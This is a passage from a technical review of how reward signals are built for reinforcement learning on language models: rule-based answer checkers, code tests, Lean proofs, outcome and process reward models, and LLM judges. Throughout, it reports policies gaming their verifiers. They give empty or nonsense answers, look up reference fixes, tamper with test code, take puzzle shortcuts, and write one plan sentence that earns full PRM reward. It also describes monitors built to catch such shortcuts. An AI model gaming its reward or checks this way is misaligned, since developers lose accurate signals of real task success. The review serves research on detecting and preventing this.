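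Adding a model to the rules was still worthwhile in training. When Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using the rules alone gave an average accuracy of 55.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Adding a general reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters raised this to 57.3% and lengthened training by about a quarter. In general science, where the rules reject more than half of correct answers, training with a hybrid of rules and a specially trained verifier gave 45.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a graduate-level test, compared with 41.4% for rules alone.

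Xu and colleagues reduced the overhead to 6% with TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier fine-tuned on 159,000 examples, half of them correct answers. It outputs only "True" or "False". They also built a version that reasons first, but it was too slow to be practical in training.

| Policy and reward | Hard-to-verify questions | MATH | AMC | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules | 58.6% | 72.4% | 44.6% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
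| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7% | 73.4% | 43.4% | 32.4% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | 62.7% | 79.8% | 48.2% | 38.0% | 57.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1% | 80.8% | 53.0% | 37.0% | 60.0% |

Most of the improvement is on 250 questions that the researchers chose because rules mark them badly. On the other three benchmarks, the average gain is 0.2 points for the first policy and 1.6 for the second, though the rule checker scored these benchmarks and may have missed some of the gain. The researchers also selected training questions on which the rule checker had already rejected right answers, so a developer whose references are all plain numbers should expect a smaller gain.

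### A more accurate verifier that the policy exploited

Huang and colleagues then tried to improve their hybrid by fine-tuning its 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 examples of correct verification. On answers the rules had rejected, the model's average precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. A developer comparing the two versions on a fixed test set would have picked the fine-tuned one.

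The run with this verifier looked normal for about 450 training iterations. Then the verifier reward rose sharply while the oracle reward, with GPT-4o as a stand-in for the oracle, fell steeply. The policy had started to answer with a single symbol or long meaningless text, and the verifier accepted both. Accuracy averaged 55.6% at the best checkpoint, hardly better than with rules alone, and later collapsed.

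The same thing happened on two other datasets. On the harder mathematics set, the run peaked at 55.5%, compared with 58.7% with rules alone. On general science, it reached 35.9%, slightly below the 36.4% the model scored before training.

Huang and colleagues tested verifiers for this weakness by pairing 471 questions with 13 kinds of empty or manipulative answer. The fine-tuned verifier accepted 29.5% of answers that were only a symbol. The original model accepted 23.6%, even though no hacking had appeared in the training run that used it as the verifier. The researchers suspect that the policy in that run was too weak to find the flaw, so a stronger one might still exploit it.

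xVerify-3B, a discriminative verifier that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning, was much harder to fool. It accepted about 1% or less of the answers in each of the six main categories, and in a training run its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's verdicts. Huang and colleagues argue that a misleading answer has more chances to influence the verdict when the verifier writes out its reasoning. That is plausible, but they tested only one family of discriminative verifiers, and its training data may also have helped.

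### Questions with many right answers

Some tasks have many correct answers. If a question asks for a graph with certain properties, any graph with those properties is correct, so the checker should test for them. Comparing answers with a stored example would reject nearly all correct graphs. In *ComBench* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad combinatorics, human reviewers confirm that each checker covers every essential constraint, rejects plausible but invalid objects and accepts valid objects other than the stored example.

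*Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) applies this idea to theorems with a condition removed. The policy must find an object that meets the remaining conditions but breaks the conclusion, and a program written for that theorem checks it. A mathematically trained author independently judged 177 of the programs' verdicts and agreed with 173.

Among the disagreements, the program accepted one object that met the conditions but didn't violate the conclusion, and another that was malformed. In one of the rejected cases, the theorem was still true without the missing condition, so the policy correctly answered that no counterexample existed. The program marked this answer wrong because it required an object.

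### Tests as the reward for code

For programming tasks, the reward usually comes from running tests. The Qwen team, in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), describes how Alibaba's model developers turn existing software projects into training tasks. They start with a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project, that a maintainer has accepted and that links to a report of the problem it solves. They then:

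1. split the change into the fix and the tests that came with it;
2. restore the project to its state before the fix;
3. give the policy the problem report and the unfixed code;
4. run the tests on whatever the policy produces.

People who build bug-fixing tasks keep a task only if its tests fail on the old code and pass after the original fix. This shows that the tests distinguish those two versions, but the policy will write a third. Suppose a calendar program crashes on 29 February, and the new test checks only 29 February 2024. A patch that handles only that date will pass, although the program will crash again in 2028. If the test also requires the exact wording of a message that the bug report never mentions, a correct fix that words it differently will fail.

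The Qwen team found mismatches between instructions and tests in real tasks. Some instructions were only a few words long or referred to private discussions. Some tests checked a function unrelated to the instruction, or required solutions to reproduce a typing error from the original code. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) adds that a verifier can reward code that doesn't do what was intended if it runs only tests that the policy can see, or accepts printed output as proof of success.

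### How often tests accept a wrong patch

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used language models to attack 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs. In 22.4% of the tasks, the tests accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With a stronger attacking model, the rate rose to 57.8%, so it depends on the attacker as well as the tests.

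A fix that behaves differently isn't always wrong, because a bug may have several valid fixes. Counting only differences on inputs the bug report describes gives rates of 8.2% and 21.8%. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar finding for MBPP, a set of short programming exercises. Its original tests accepted 15.3% of the samples that a larger test suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of such samples were wrong.

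Attacks show that tests can accept wrong fixes. To see whether this had happened in real training data, Rajan examined 873 patches that developers had used to fine-tune an open coding agent. All of them had passed their tests. A language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes, though the figure ranges from 6.4% to 10.5% depending on which model reviews are counted. No person labelled these cases. Rajan makes no claim about the effect on training, but cites *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), which found an effect of only 0.20 points on held-out problems.

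Tests added to catch wrong patches need checking too. When a language model wrote tests to block the known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests with a clear result failed on the reference fix. Used as a training reward, those tests would have penalized correct work. An LLM judge was little help in sorting good tests from bad. Rajan could check 61 of its approvals by running the code, and 30 were wrong.

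### What the Qwen team's figures measure

The Qwen team used two defences. The first was an agent that inspected each task before training and judged whether the instruction was clear and whether the tests matched it. On tasks that people had labelled, the agent judged clarity well but had more trouble with matching. In the best setup, 76% of the tasks it passed as matched were correctly classified, and it found 87% of all matched tasks. Training on the filtered tasks improved results on two of three coding benchmarks and left the third about the same.

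The filter also found many badly specified tasks among those the policy never solved. A developer who takes a zero success rate to mean that a task is hard may therefore keep using compute on tasks that no one could solve as written.

The second defence is to monitor the policy's actions. A patch can pass the tests because the policy looked up the original fix, and the tests can't detect this. A monitor checks the commands, network use and edited files in each rollout and lowers the reward when they match a known kind of shortcut. Between training intervals, another agent reviews recent rollouts and adds any new shortcuts to the list of known ones.

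Averaged over three benchmarks, the share of attempts that passed with a detected shortcut was 28.57% without the monitor and 0.56% with it. The share that passed without a detected shortcut was 40.22% without the monitor and 60.53% with it. The paper's introduction attributes this improvement to both the monitor and the task filter, but the table behind the figures compares runs with and without the monitor, so it doesn't measure the task filter's contribution.

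Adding the two shares gives the ordinary pass rate, which fell from 68.8% without monitoring to 61.1% with it, even though the share of problems solved by permitted means rose by 20 points. Some of that rise probably comes from problems that the unmonitored policy could have solved honestly but looked up instead, so it doesn't mean that the policy became able to solve another fifth of the problems.

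"Clean" also means only that this monitor found no shortcut. The same monitor supplied the training penalty and the final score, so a solution using a shortcut missing from its list would count as clean. Independent reviewers reading a sample of the clean solutions would give a better estimate. The large fall in detected shortcuts is still good evidence that the penalty changed how the policy worked. In the unmonitored run, clean performance dropped sharply late in training.

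Hardening the environment had already stopped some shortcuts from raising the pass rate. In an earlier analysis of a policy that solved 60.0% of its training tasks, rollouts that tampered with the evaluation code passed 41.5% of the time, while those that retrieved an existing solution passed 72.3%. These are correlations, since the policy may use different shortcuts on different tasks, but they suggest that protecting the tests does not solve the problem of looked-up answers.

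### An exact check of the wrong property

The logic checker in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* checks labels without error but doesn't require a general rule. In a small version of the task, train 0 has a red car and goes east, while train 1 has a blue car and goes west. The policy should propose a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". A response that only states that train 0 goes east also gets both labels right, so it receives full reward.

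The researchers closed this gap by renaming the trains and cars, leaving their colours and other attributes unchanged, and checking the same response against the renamed problem. The red-car rule still works, but a statement about "train 0" no longer refers to anything. A response is a shortcut if it passes the original check but fails the one with renamed objects.

They applied both checks to 1,000 problems per model. GPT-5 took 4 shortcuts and the much smaller GPT-5 nano took 368. GPT-5 mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the middle one and over 80 at the highest. Models that the researchers classed as trained without RLVR took none, although the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models. RLVR doesn't always lead to shortcuts. Olmo-3 32B was trained with it and took none, though Olmo-3.1 32B, trained in the same way for longer, took 13.

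A controlled experiment gives stronger evidence about the cause. The researchers trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps, changing only the check used as the reward. When they trained with the original check, rewards under the two checks separated near step 250 and ended about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. When they trained with the renaming check, the two rewards did not separate. The experiment covered one pair of runs on one type of puzzle.

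A policy can pass the renaming check without finding the general rule. Its response could describe each eastbound train by its unique combination of colours and lengths, and that description would still hold after the names changed. Testing the rule on new trains would catch this. Both checks change something that shouldn't affect a real solution, and code tests can do the same with inputs the policy has never seen.

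### What Lean certifies

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Its kernel, a small core program, checks that each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic and from accepted axioms. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement matches the original problem, which a person or, often, a language model first had to translate into Lean.

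*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five collections of Lean problems that developers use to measure theorem-proving models. Faulty translations of problems into Lean can produce either kind of verifier error.

| Fault | Example | Effect on a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the problem is missing | The problem asks for an inequality and the cases of equality, but the statement has only the inequality | Half a solution earns full reward |
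| The assumptions contradict each other | A condition defines the smallest period of a sequence but lets zero count as a smaller period | A trivial proof earns reward, because anything follows from a contradiction |
| Lean's arithmetic differs from ordinary arithmetic | For natural numbers, Lean computes 2 − 3 as 0 | A true claim such as a − b + b = a becomes false, so no proof can earn reward |
| The original problem is wrong | The stated solution of an equation has two variables swapped | No proof can earn reward |

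The automatic tools raised 4,833 warnings across about 10,000 problems. Only 398 of these came with a machine-checked demonstration that the statement was impossible to prove or trivially true. The 398 include repeats of the same fault, because several collections are versions of one another. Half of the 398 come from a single collection that declared statements as axioms, which lets a prover cite the statement it is supposed to prove.

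Faults in the statements distort scores in both directions. Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected 20 unprovable statements. Two proving models had solved none of the originals, but one solved three of the corrected versions and the other solved two. When other researchers repaired statements that were too weak in a different collection, success rates fell. The two effects can cancel out, so a believable average score doesn't show that the statements are sound.

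A model's proof may be the first sign that a formal statement is too weak. The AI system Aristotle solved a formal version of problem 124 from a well-known list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but this version was easier than the one Erdős had intended. No one had noticed the difference until the system returned a trivial proof.

The software around the kernel can also fail. Lean versions before 4.20.0 had a bug that could make Lean report success for a proof the kernel had never checked in the ordinary way. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 depended on this bug. A later tool, comparator, rechecks finished proofs against a short list of permitted axioms and forbids potentially unsafe shortcuts.

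Checking the meaning of a statement still takes human judgement. On 92 problems with known faults, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) uses newer models to match a paper's claims with its Lean code, but still recommends that a person confirm each match before anyone relies on it.

AI agents can help test a formalization by trying to break it. In *The Lebrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimension up to 56* (2026), agents wrote the Lean code, and the researchers considered empty or trivially true theorems the main danger. They had a GPT-6 Astra agent spend several hours trying to prove a stronger result than they thought reachable. Success would have suggested a contradiction in the Lean versions of the published results used in the proof. The researchers also checked the main statements by hand.

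### Building each kind of check

For short answers, a developer should fix the response format in the prompt, store reference answers in a form the parser can read, and compare integers exactly. The developer should then read a few hundred of the policy's rejected answers. If hardly any are correct, the rules are enough. If many are, the developer should improve the parser first, then add a small discriminative model that checks only the answers the rules reject. Empty and nonsensical answers should never reach this model, and a simple rule can reject most of them. When a question has several valid answers, the program should test whether the response has the required properties.

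Every coding task needs tests that fail before the reference fix and pass after it. Someone should also check that the instructions specify what the tests require. Extra tests are worth adding only if the reference fix passes them and a known wrong patch fails them. The policy should have no access to later versions of the project, and no network connection unless the task needs one. A monitor can then check the policy's actions for other ways of obtaining the answer.

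For formal proofs, the developer should pin the Lean version, list the axioms each accepted proof uses, and declare unsolved problems with Lean's `proof_wanted` keyword, which prevents other proofs from citing them. Before training, an automated prover should try to disprove each statement and derive a contradiction from its assumptions. A mathematician should then compare the surviving statements with the original problems, starting with any that the policy solves surprisingly fast.

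## Training a model to score whole solutions or single steps

An answer checker needs a reference answer, a test suite or a formal statement for every problem, while a reward model needs labels only during development. Once trained, it can score solutions to problems with no stored answer, including the method as well as the result. But its scores are predictions, and their accuracy is limited by the quality of the labels used to train it.

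### From final answers to an outcome reward model

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) set out the usual recipe for an outcome reward model (ORM) in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, the OpenAI paper that introduced GSM8K:

1. Fine-tune a language model, the generator, for two passes over the training problems.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each of the 7,500 problems, or about 750,000 in all.
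3. Label each solution right or wrong by its final answer.
4. Train another model for one pass to predict the label from the problem and the solution.

The generator is trained for only two passes over the data because its samples become too similar after that, and the ORM needs varied mistakes to learn from.

The ORM outputs a number r between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the solution is right. If y is the label (1 for right, 0 for wrong), training minimizes

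loss = −[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

Suppose a solution reaches the right answer by a trick that doesn't work in general. Its label is still 1, so training penalizes an ORM that gives the solution a low score because of the trick. An ORM that scores the solution 0.9 has a loss of 0.11, while one that detects the trick and scores the solution 0.2 has a loss of 1.61.

Other ORMs learn from comparisons. Liu and colleagues describe the standard loss for these, −log σ(r₊ − r₋), where r₊ is the score of the preferred solution, r₋ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score of 3 is meaningful only relative to another score.

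Cobbe and colleagues found that using an ORM to pick the best of 100 solutions helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. A small ORM paired with a large generator also did better than a large ORM paired with a small generator. They suspected that the ORM often relied on coarse cues instead of checking the reasoning thoroughly. Such cues may be enough to rank ordinary samples, but a policy in training can learn to produce them.

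Search alone exposed the weakness. With a 6-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose as the ORM selected from up to 400 solutions per problem, then began to fall as the pool grew further. A larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the ORM scores highly.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this kind of decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which they used to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold model's score for its responses.

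They measured optimization by KL divergence, which describes how far the policy's probabilities have moved from where they started. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed one curve when the proxy picked the best of n samples and another under reinforcement learning:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and β how fast the benefit wears off. For best of n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, it would peak at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to choosing among roughly 1,400 samples. It would fall back to zero when d is 5. The proxy score keeps rising, so a developer watching only that score would see no reason to stop.

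Larger proxies and more labels gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Penalizing the policy for drifting from its starting point had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier. The gold model is also a learned model, so these curves show how a proxy departs from the gold model but don't measure how far the gold model's scores are from people's judgments.

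Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, the improvement over the starting policy is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread in quality among responses, and p is the share of responses relevant to a given prompt. M comparisons can give information about at most 2M responses, and the best of N random draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of log N.

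The room to optimize therefore grows slowly with more data. With p = 1, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the useful divergence from 9.9 to 12.2 and the ceiling on improvement by 11%. Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The bound assumes that nobody used information about quality to choose the comparisons, so it doesn't cover a reward model that developers keep retraining on the policy's best recent answers.

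### Labelling single steps

A process reward model (PRM) can use the same loss as an ORM, summed over the steps of a solution, but the step labels are hard to get. Human labels, like the 800,000 that Lightman and colleagues collected, are expensive, and researchers since then have mostly looked for a substitute.

The best-known substitute comes from *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which defines a good step as one that can still lead to the right answer. To label a step, a language model (the completer) writes several continuations from that point, and a program checks their final answers. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach it.

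Suppose the problem is 17 × 24, and a solution contains the step "17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 78". The second product should be 68. The completer writes eight continuations. Six recompute the product and reach 408, and two keep the error and reach 418. The hard label is 1 and the soft label is 0.75, so a step with an arithmetic error goes into the training data as good.

Extra continuations make hard labels worse in such cases. If each continuation has a 10% chance of recovering from a faulty step, the chance that at least one recovers is 34% with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they compared hard labels with human labels for 160 steps. Agreement reached 86% with four continuations and then declined.

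Hard problems cause the opposite error. If the completer succeeds only 5% of the time from a sound step, there is a 66% chance that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a label of 0. The label therefore depends on the completer's ability as well as on the step.

The method also uses a lot of compute, since a ten-step solution with eight continuations per step needs 80 continuations. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how an earlier system, OmegaPRM, reduces this by using binary search to find the first wrong step. OmegaPRM tests the middle of the solution, then the middle of whichever half must contain the error, so a 16-step solution needs about four tests instead of up to sixteen. This works only if continuations stop succeeding after the first error, and the multiplication example shows that they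 may not.

### Which labels teach a model to find errors

ProcessBench, which Zheng and colleagues released in 2024, tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution, or recognize that there isn't one. Human annotators marked the errors in solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on sound ones, so a model can't score well by approving everything. On Omni-MATH, one PRM located 4% of the errors and passed 95% of the sound solutions, for an F1 of 7.7.

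That PRM was trained on the public *Math-Shepherd* labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compared it with PRMs trained on other labels. They also had each PRM pick the best of eight solutions to each problem in seven mathematics benchmarks.

| Source of step labels | Labelled solutions | Accuracy, best of eight | ProcessBench F1 |
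|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled continuations, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 64.3% | 28.9 |
| Sampled continuations, the team's own data | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| LLM judge, the same solutions | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRM trained on human labels was best at finding errors, even though it had the smallest dataset and its labels covered only MATH problems. The ranking was nearly reversed when the PRMs had to pick the best of eight answers, and all four did worse than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-eight accuracy counts only the final answer, so a PRM that rejects a solution with faulty reasoning but a correct answer gets no credit and may lose a point.

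Zhang and colleagues looked separately at ProcessBench solutions with a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* labels located the error in 3.8% of these on average, compared with 38.2% for the PRM trained on human labels. Several published PRMs also gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests they had shifted towards scoring the answer, as an ORM does.

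Their remedy was to keep a solution only if the sampled continuations and an LLM judge placed the first error at the same step. In the multiplication example, the judge would probably mark the step wrong while sampling marks it good, so the filter would discard the solution. The filter kept about 40% of the data, and a PRM trained on that data did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. The filter can't catch an error that both methods miss, such as a subtle slip that the judge overlooks and the completer usually repairs.

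When Zhang and colleagues required more of the eight sampled continuations to succeed before labeling a step good, results got worse on both tests. A stricter rule identifies more faulty steps, but it presumably also mislabels more sound steps on hard problems.

With a larger filtered dataset, the team's PRMs reached an average F1 of 73.5 at 7 billion parameters and 78.3 at 72 billion. The highest score in their comparison was 87.9, from OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model prompted as a judge. These scores date from January 2025. General models have become much stronger since, so the scores are more useful for comparing labelling methods than for judging what is now possible.

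### Step rewards from outcome labels alone

A further approach does without step labels. Liu and colleagues describe how an ORM can produce step scores as a by-product if its score takes a particular form. Developers start with two copies of a language model and train one of them on right and wrong solutions, leaving the other as a reference. The score of a step is then

r = β log(probability under the trained copy / probability under the reference copy)

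where β is a scaling constant. With β = 1, a step that the trained copy finds twice as likely as the reference does scores +0.69, and a step it finds half as likely scores −0.69. The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the step scores add up to the score for the whole solution. Training on the total therefore also determines the parts.

PRIME, a 2025 method from Cui and colleagues, uses rewards of this kind in reinforcement learning. The labels take little effort to get, because an answer checker can supply them. The evidence that the scores locate errors is weaker. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, two PRMs from the same group scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench, and on GSM8K they classified fewer than half of the sound solutions as sound. They may still be useful for spreading credit over a solution when an answer check decides the overall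 reward.

### Turning step scores into one reward

GRPO needs one reward per rollout, so a developer who trains on step scores usually has to combine them. The table applies four rules for combining scores to some invented solutions.

| Solution | Last score | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three sound steps at 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Ten padded steps at 0.9 | 0.90 | 9.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
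| Five steps, four at 0.9 and a wrong third step at 0.2 | 0.90 | 3.80 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
| One empty opening sentence at 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The sum ranks the sound solution below the one with a wrong step and far below the padded one, because every extra step with a positive score adds reward. The product and the minimum both rank the three sound steps above the padded solution and the one with the wrong step. But they give the empty sentence the highest score, because it contains nothing to mark down.

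The right rule also depends on what the scores mean. If each score is the probability that a step is correct, a product or minimum makes sense. A PRM trained on sampled continuations instead estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, and its last score already takes the whole solution into account. Zhang and colleagues found that when choosing among answers, the last score worked best for such PRMs, and the product and minimum worked better for PRMs trained on human or judge labels.

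In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that adding up step scores is the main reason PRMs get hacked in training. Standard reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of all rewards from that point on. Their method, PURE, instead credits a step with the lowest reward still to come, except that steps after the lowest-scoring one get zero credit.

A training example from the PURE paper shows the difference. The response had three planning steps, which scored high, followed by six solution steps, which went wrong partway through. With summation, the first step received a return of +2.54, so training made the planning more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely. Policies trained this way raised their reward by planning without solving anything. PURE gave the same first step a return of −0.14 and lowered the probability of every step, most of all the first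 wrong one.

Cheng and colleagues trained three Qwen models. Summing the step rewards made training collapse almost immediately. PURE, using only a process reward model (PRM), matched the performance of training with an answer check in about 30% of the training steps. The best model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained using PURE with 10% answer-check rewards. It scored 82.5% on the AMC 2023 competition and averaged 53.3% across five benchmarks.

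PURE reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. Cheng and colleagues also describe policies that cut their responses to a single step, or to none. Long, repetitive responses that the answer checker accepted as correct could make a run collapse within five updates.

### A policy trained against a PRM

A PRM can give a high score to an obviously wrong step, even in ordinary text. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) describe a PRM that scored a step 0.973 although it required x to be both at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. The PRM was guiding a search, and the high score led to a wrong answer. They attribute this to annotators favouring certain phrasings and step lengths, which the PRM learns to reward along with correctness.

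In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this more systematically. They used GPT-4o to edit solutions from ProcessBench, or the matching questions, in eight ways. Four of the edits kept the meaning and should not have changed the score, while the other four should have lowered it sharply. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1, for two 7-billion-parameter PRMs, one from Skywork and one from Zhang and colleagues' Qwen team.

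| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| No question at all | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Changes in wording had little effect on either PRM's scores, which is good. But adding an unfounded assumption barely changed the Skywork model's scores, and the Qwen model scored solutions almost as highly without the question as with it. The paper is inconsistent about what happens when solutions are paired with unrelated questions. Its text describes heavy penalties from the Skywork model for most mismatches and hardly any change from the Qwen model, but its averages show a larger drop for the Qwen model. Tiwari and colleagues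 also searched automatically for strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They found some that worked well on a small Skywork PRM but none that worked on the Qwen PRM.

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, a hard American school math competition, using PRM scores as the only reward. When the reward was the score a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM gave to the last step, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, but accuracy never passed 3% to 4%.

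With the Qwen PRM, and each solution scored by its lowest-scoring step, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to answer every problem with one sentence saying that it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence contains no error, so the lowest step score was perfect. The search for adversarial strings had suggested that this PRM was the more robust of the two, and Tiwari and colleagues had credited the minimum rule for that. But in training, the same rule let the policy earn full reward without attempting a solution.

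Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork policy had learned by rephrasing its solutions to new problems from AIME 2025 without changing the mathematics. The average reward was 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training, and 0.472 after the solutions were rephrased. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. They attribute that part to style and the remaining 57% to content. Accuracy on the training problems had hardly changed, so "content" here can't mean correct solutions. It may include structure or mathematical detail that remains after rewording and raises the PRM's score without solving the problem.

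The experiment was a harsh test because the policy was small and trained on one year's problems from a single competition, nearly all of them too hard for it. In Agrawal and colleagues' experiments, the same model got between 0% and 3.3% on AIME 2024 even after training on MATH with an ordinary answer check, so low accuracy alone doesn't show that the PRM did any damage. The better evidence is that the reward rose nearly to its maximum while accuracy didn't change, and that one policy stopped attempting the problems. A stronger policy with easier problems could have raised its score by solving them correctly. Agrawal and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter policy lost almost no accuracy when trained on a PRM's product score.

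### Keeping the answer check in charge

Agrawal and colleagues address this danger with *VeriGate*, which uses the PRM only when every rollout in a group fails the answer check. An empty sentence therefore can't get a higher reward than a correct solution in the same group.

When Agrawal and colleagues removed this gate and used the same step rewards on every prompt, the small model's average over six tests fell to 21.7%, about three points below plain GRPO.

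*VeriGate* also proves that one kind of hacking has no effect on its step rewards. If a stylistic habit raises all the summed scores in a group by the same amount, or multiplies them by the same factor, the advantages don't change, because the formula subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. The proof doesn't cover a trick that only some rollouts use. Because *VeriGate* adds up step scores, the first of ten padded steps scoring 0.9 each gets 9.0, while the first of three sound steps scoring 0.95 each gets 2.85. Padding could therefore still raise a rollout's advantages in a group where every answer is wrong.

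The gate also applies the PRM where it is least reliable. Groups in which every rollout fails come mostly from hard problems, and Agrawal and colleagues found that the Qwen PRM's scores matched correctness fairly well on MATH problems but much less well on harder sets.

To check for hacking, *VeriGate* scored trained policies with a PRM that was not used in training, the one from *Math-Shepherd*. A policy trained directly on the Qwen PRM's product score got 0.51 from that PRM and 0.03 from the *Math-Shepherd* PRM. The *VeriGate* policy got 0.20 and 0.14. This is good evidence that the *VeriGate* policy had adapted less to the quirks of one PRM, but not that it was better at solving problems, since both policies answered fewer than 2% of these problems correctly and the *Math-Shepherd* PRM is poor at finding errors. Developers can still easily use the comparison as a warning sign, since a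 large gap between the two scores suggests that the policy has adapted to one PRM's quirks.

### PRMs that reason before they score

Another response to these failures is to build a better PRM. The models that Tiwari and colleagues attacked read a step and output a number. Liu and colleagues survey newer PRMs that write an analysis before giving a score. ThinkPRM was trained to do this on long written verifications, and GenPRM also writes and runs code to check calculations. When both kinds of reward model start from the same base model, the kind that writes an analysis is usually better at choosing among answers and guiding search.

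The ProcessBench results also support this. QwQ-32B-Preview, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 71.5 as a judge, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an ordinary model more than twice as large, scored 61.2. A judge that writes out its analysis might well notice an impossible condition on x, but it needs more time and compute for each verdict, which matters when a training run needs millions of them.

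Better error-finding may not make a PRM harder to exploit. Huang and colleagues' answer verifiers accepted more empty answers when they wrote out their reasoning than when they gave a verdict directly. The sentence that fooled the Qwen model contains no error, so a PRM has to check whether the step makes progress.

StepWiser, another of the PRMs in Liu and colleagues' survey, comes closer to judging that. It also writes an analysis, but its training labels come from how much each part of a solution changes the success rate of sampled continuations. An opening sentence that only announces a plan barely changes that rate, so it should get almost no credit. If 95% of continuations succeed before the faulty multiplication and 75% after it, that step counts as a loss, even though most continuations still reach 408.

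## Using language models as judges and critics

A general language model can grade answers by following written instructions, without labelled solutions or further training. It can also grade explanations, medical advice and essays, where a good response can take many forms. How reliable its grades are depends a lot on what information it is given besides the response.

Suppose a response attributes the Moon's phases to Earth's shadow, a common mistake. A judge with a reference answer ("we see varying parts of its sunlit half") only has to notice that the two explanations differ. A judge with a rubric penalizes the response if one of the criteria covers this mistake. Without a reference answer or a rubric, the judge has to know what causes the phases.

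The judge may return yes or no, a score, or a choice between two responses. Whole-number scores produce many ties, so developers often average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. If a judge assigns 60% probability to a 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is 7.4. Comparing responses in pairs uses far more compute than scoring each one, because a group of eight rollouts contains 28 pairs.

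### Empty answers that pass a comparison

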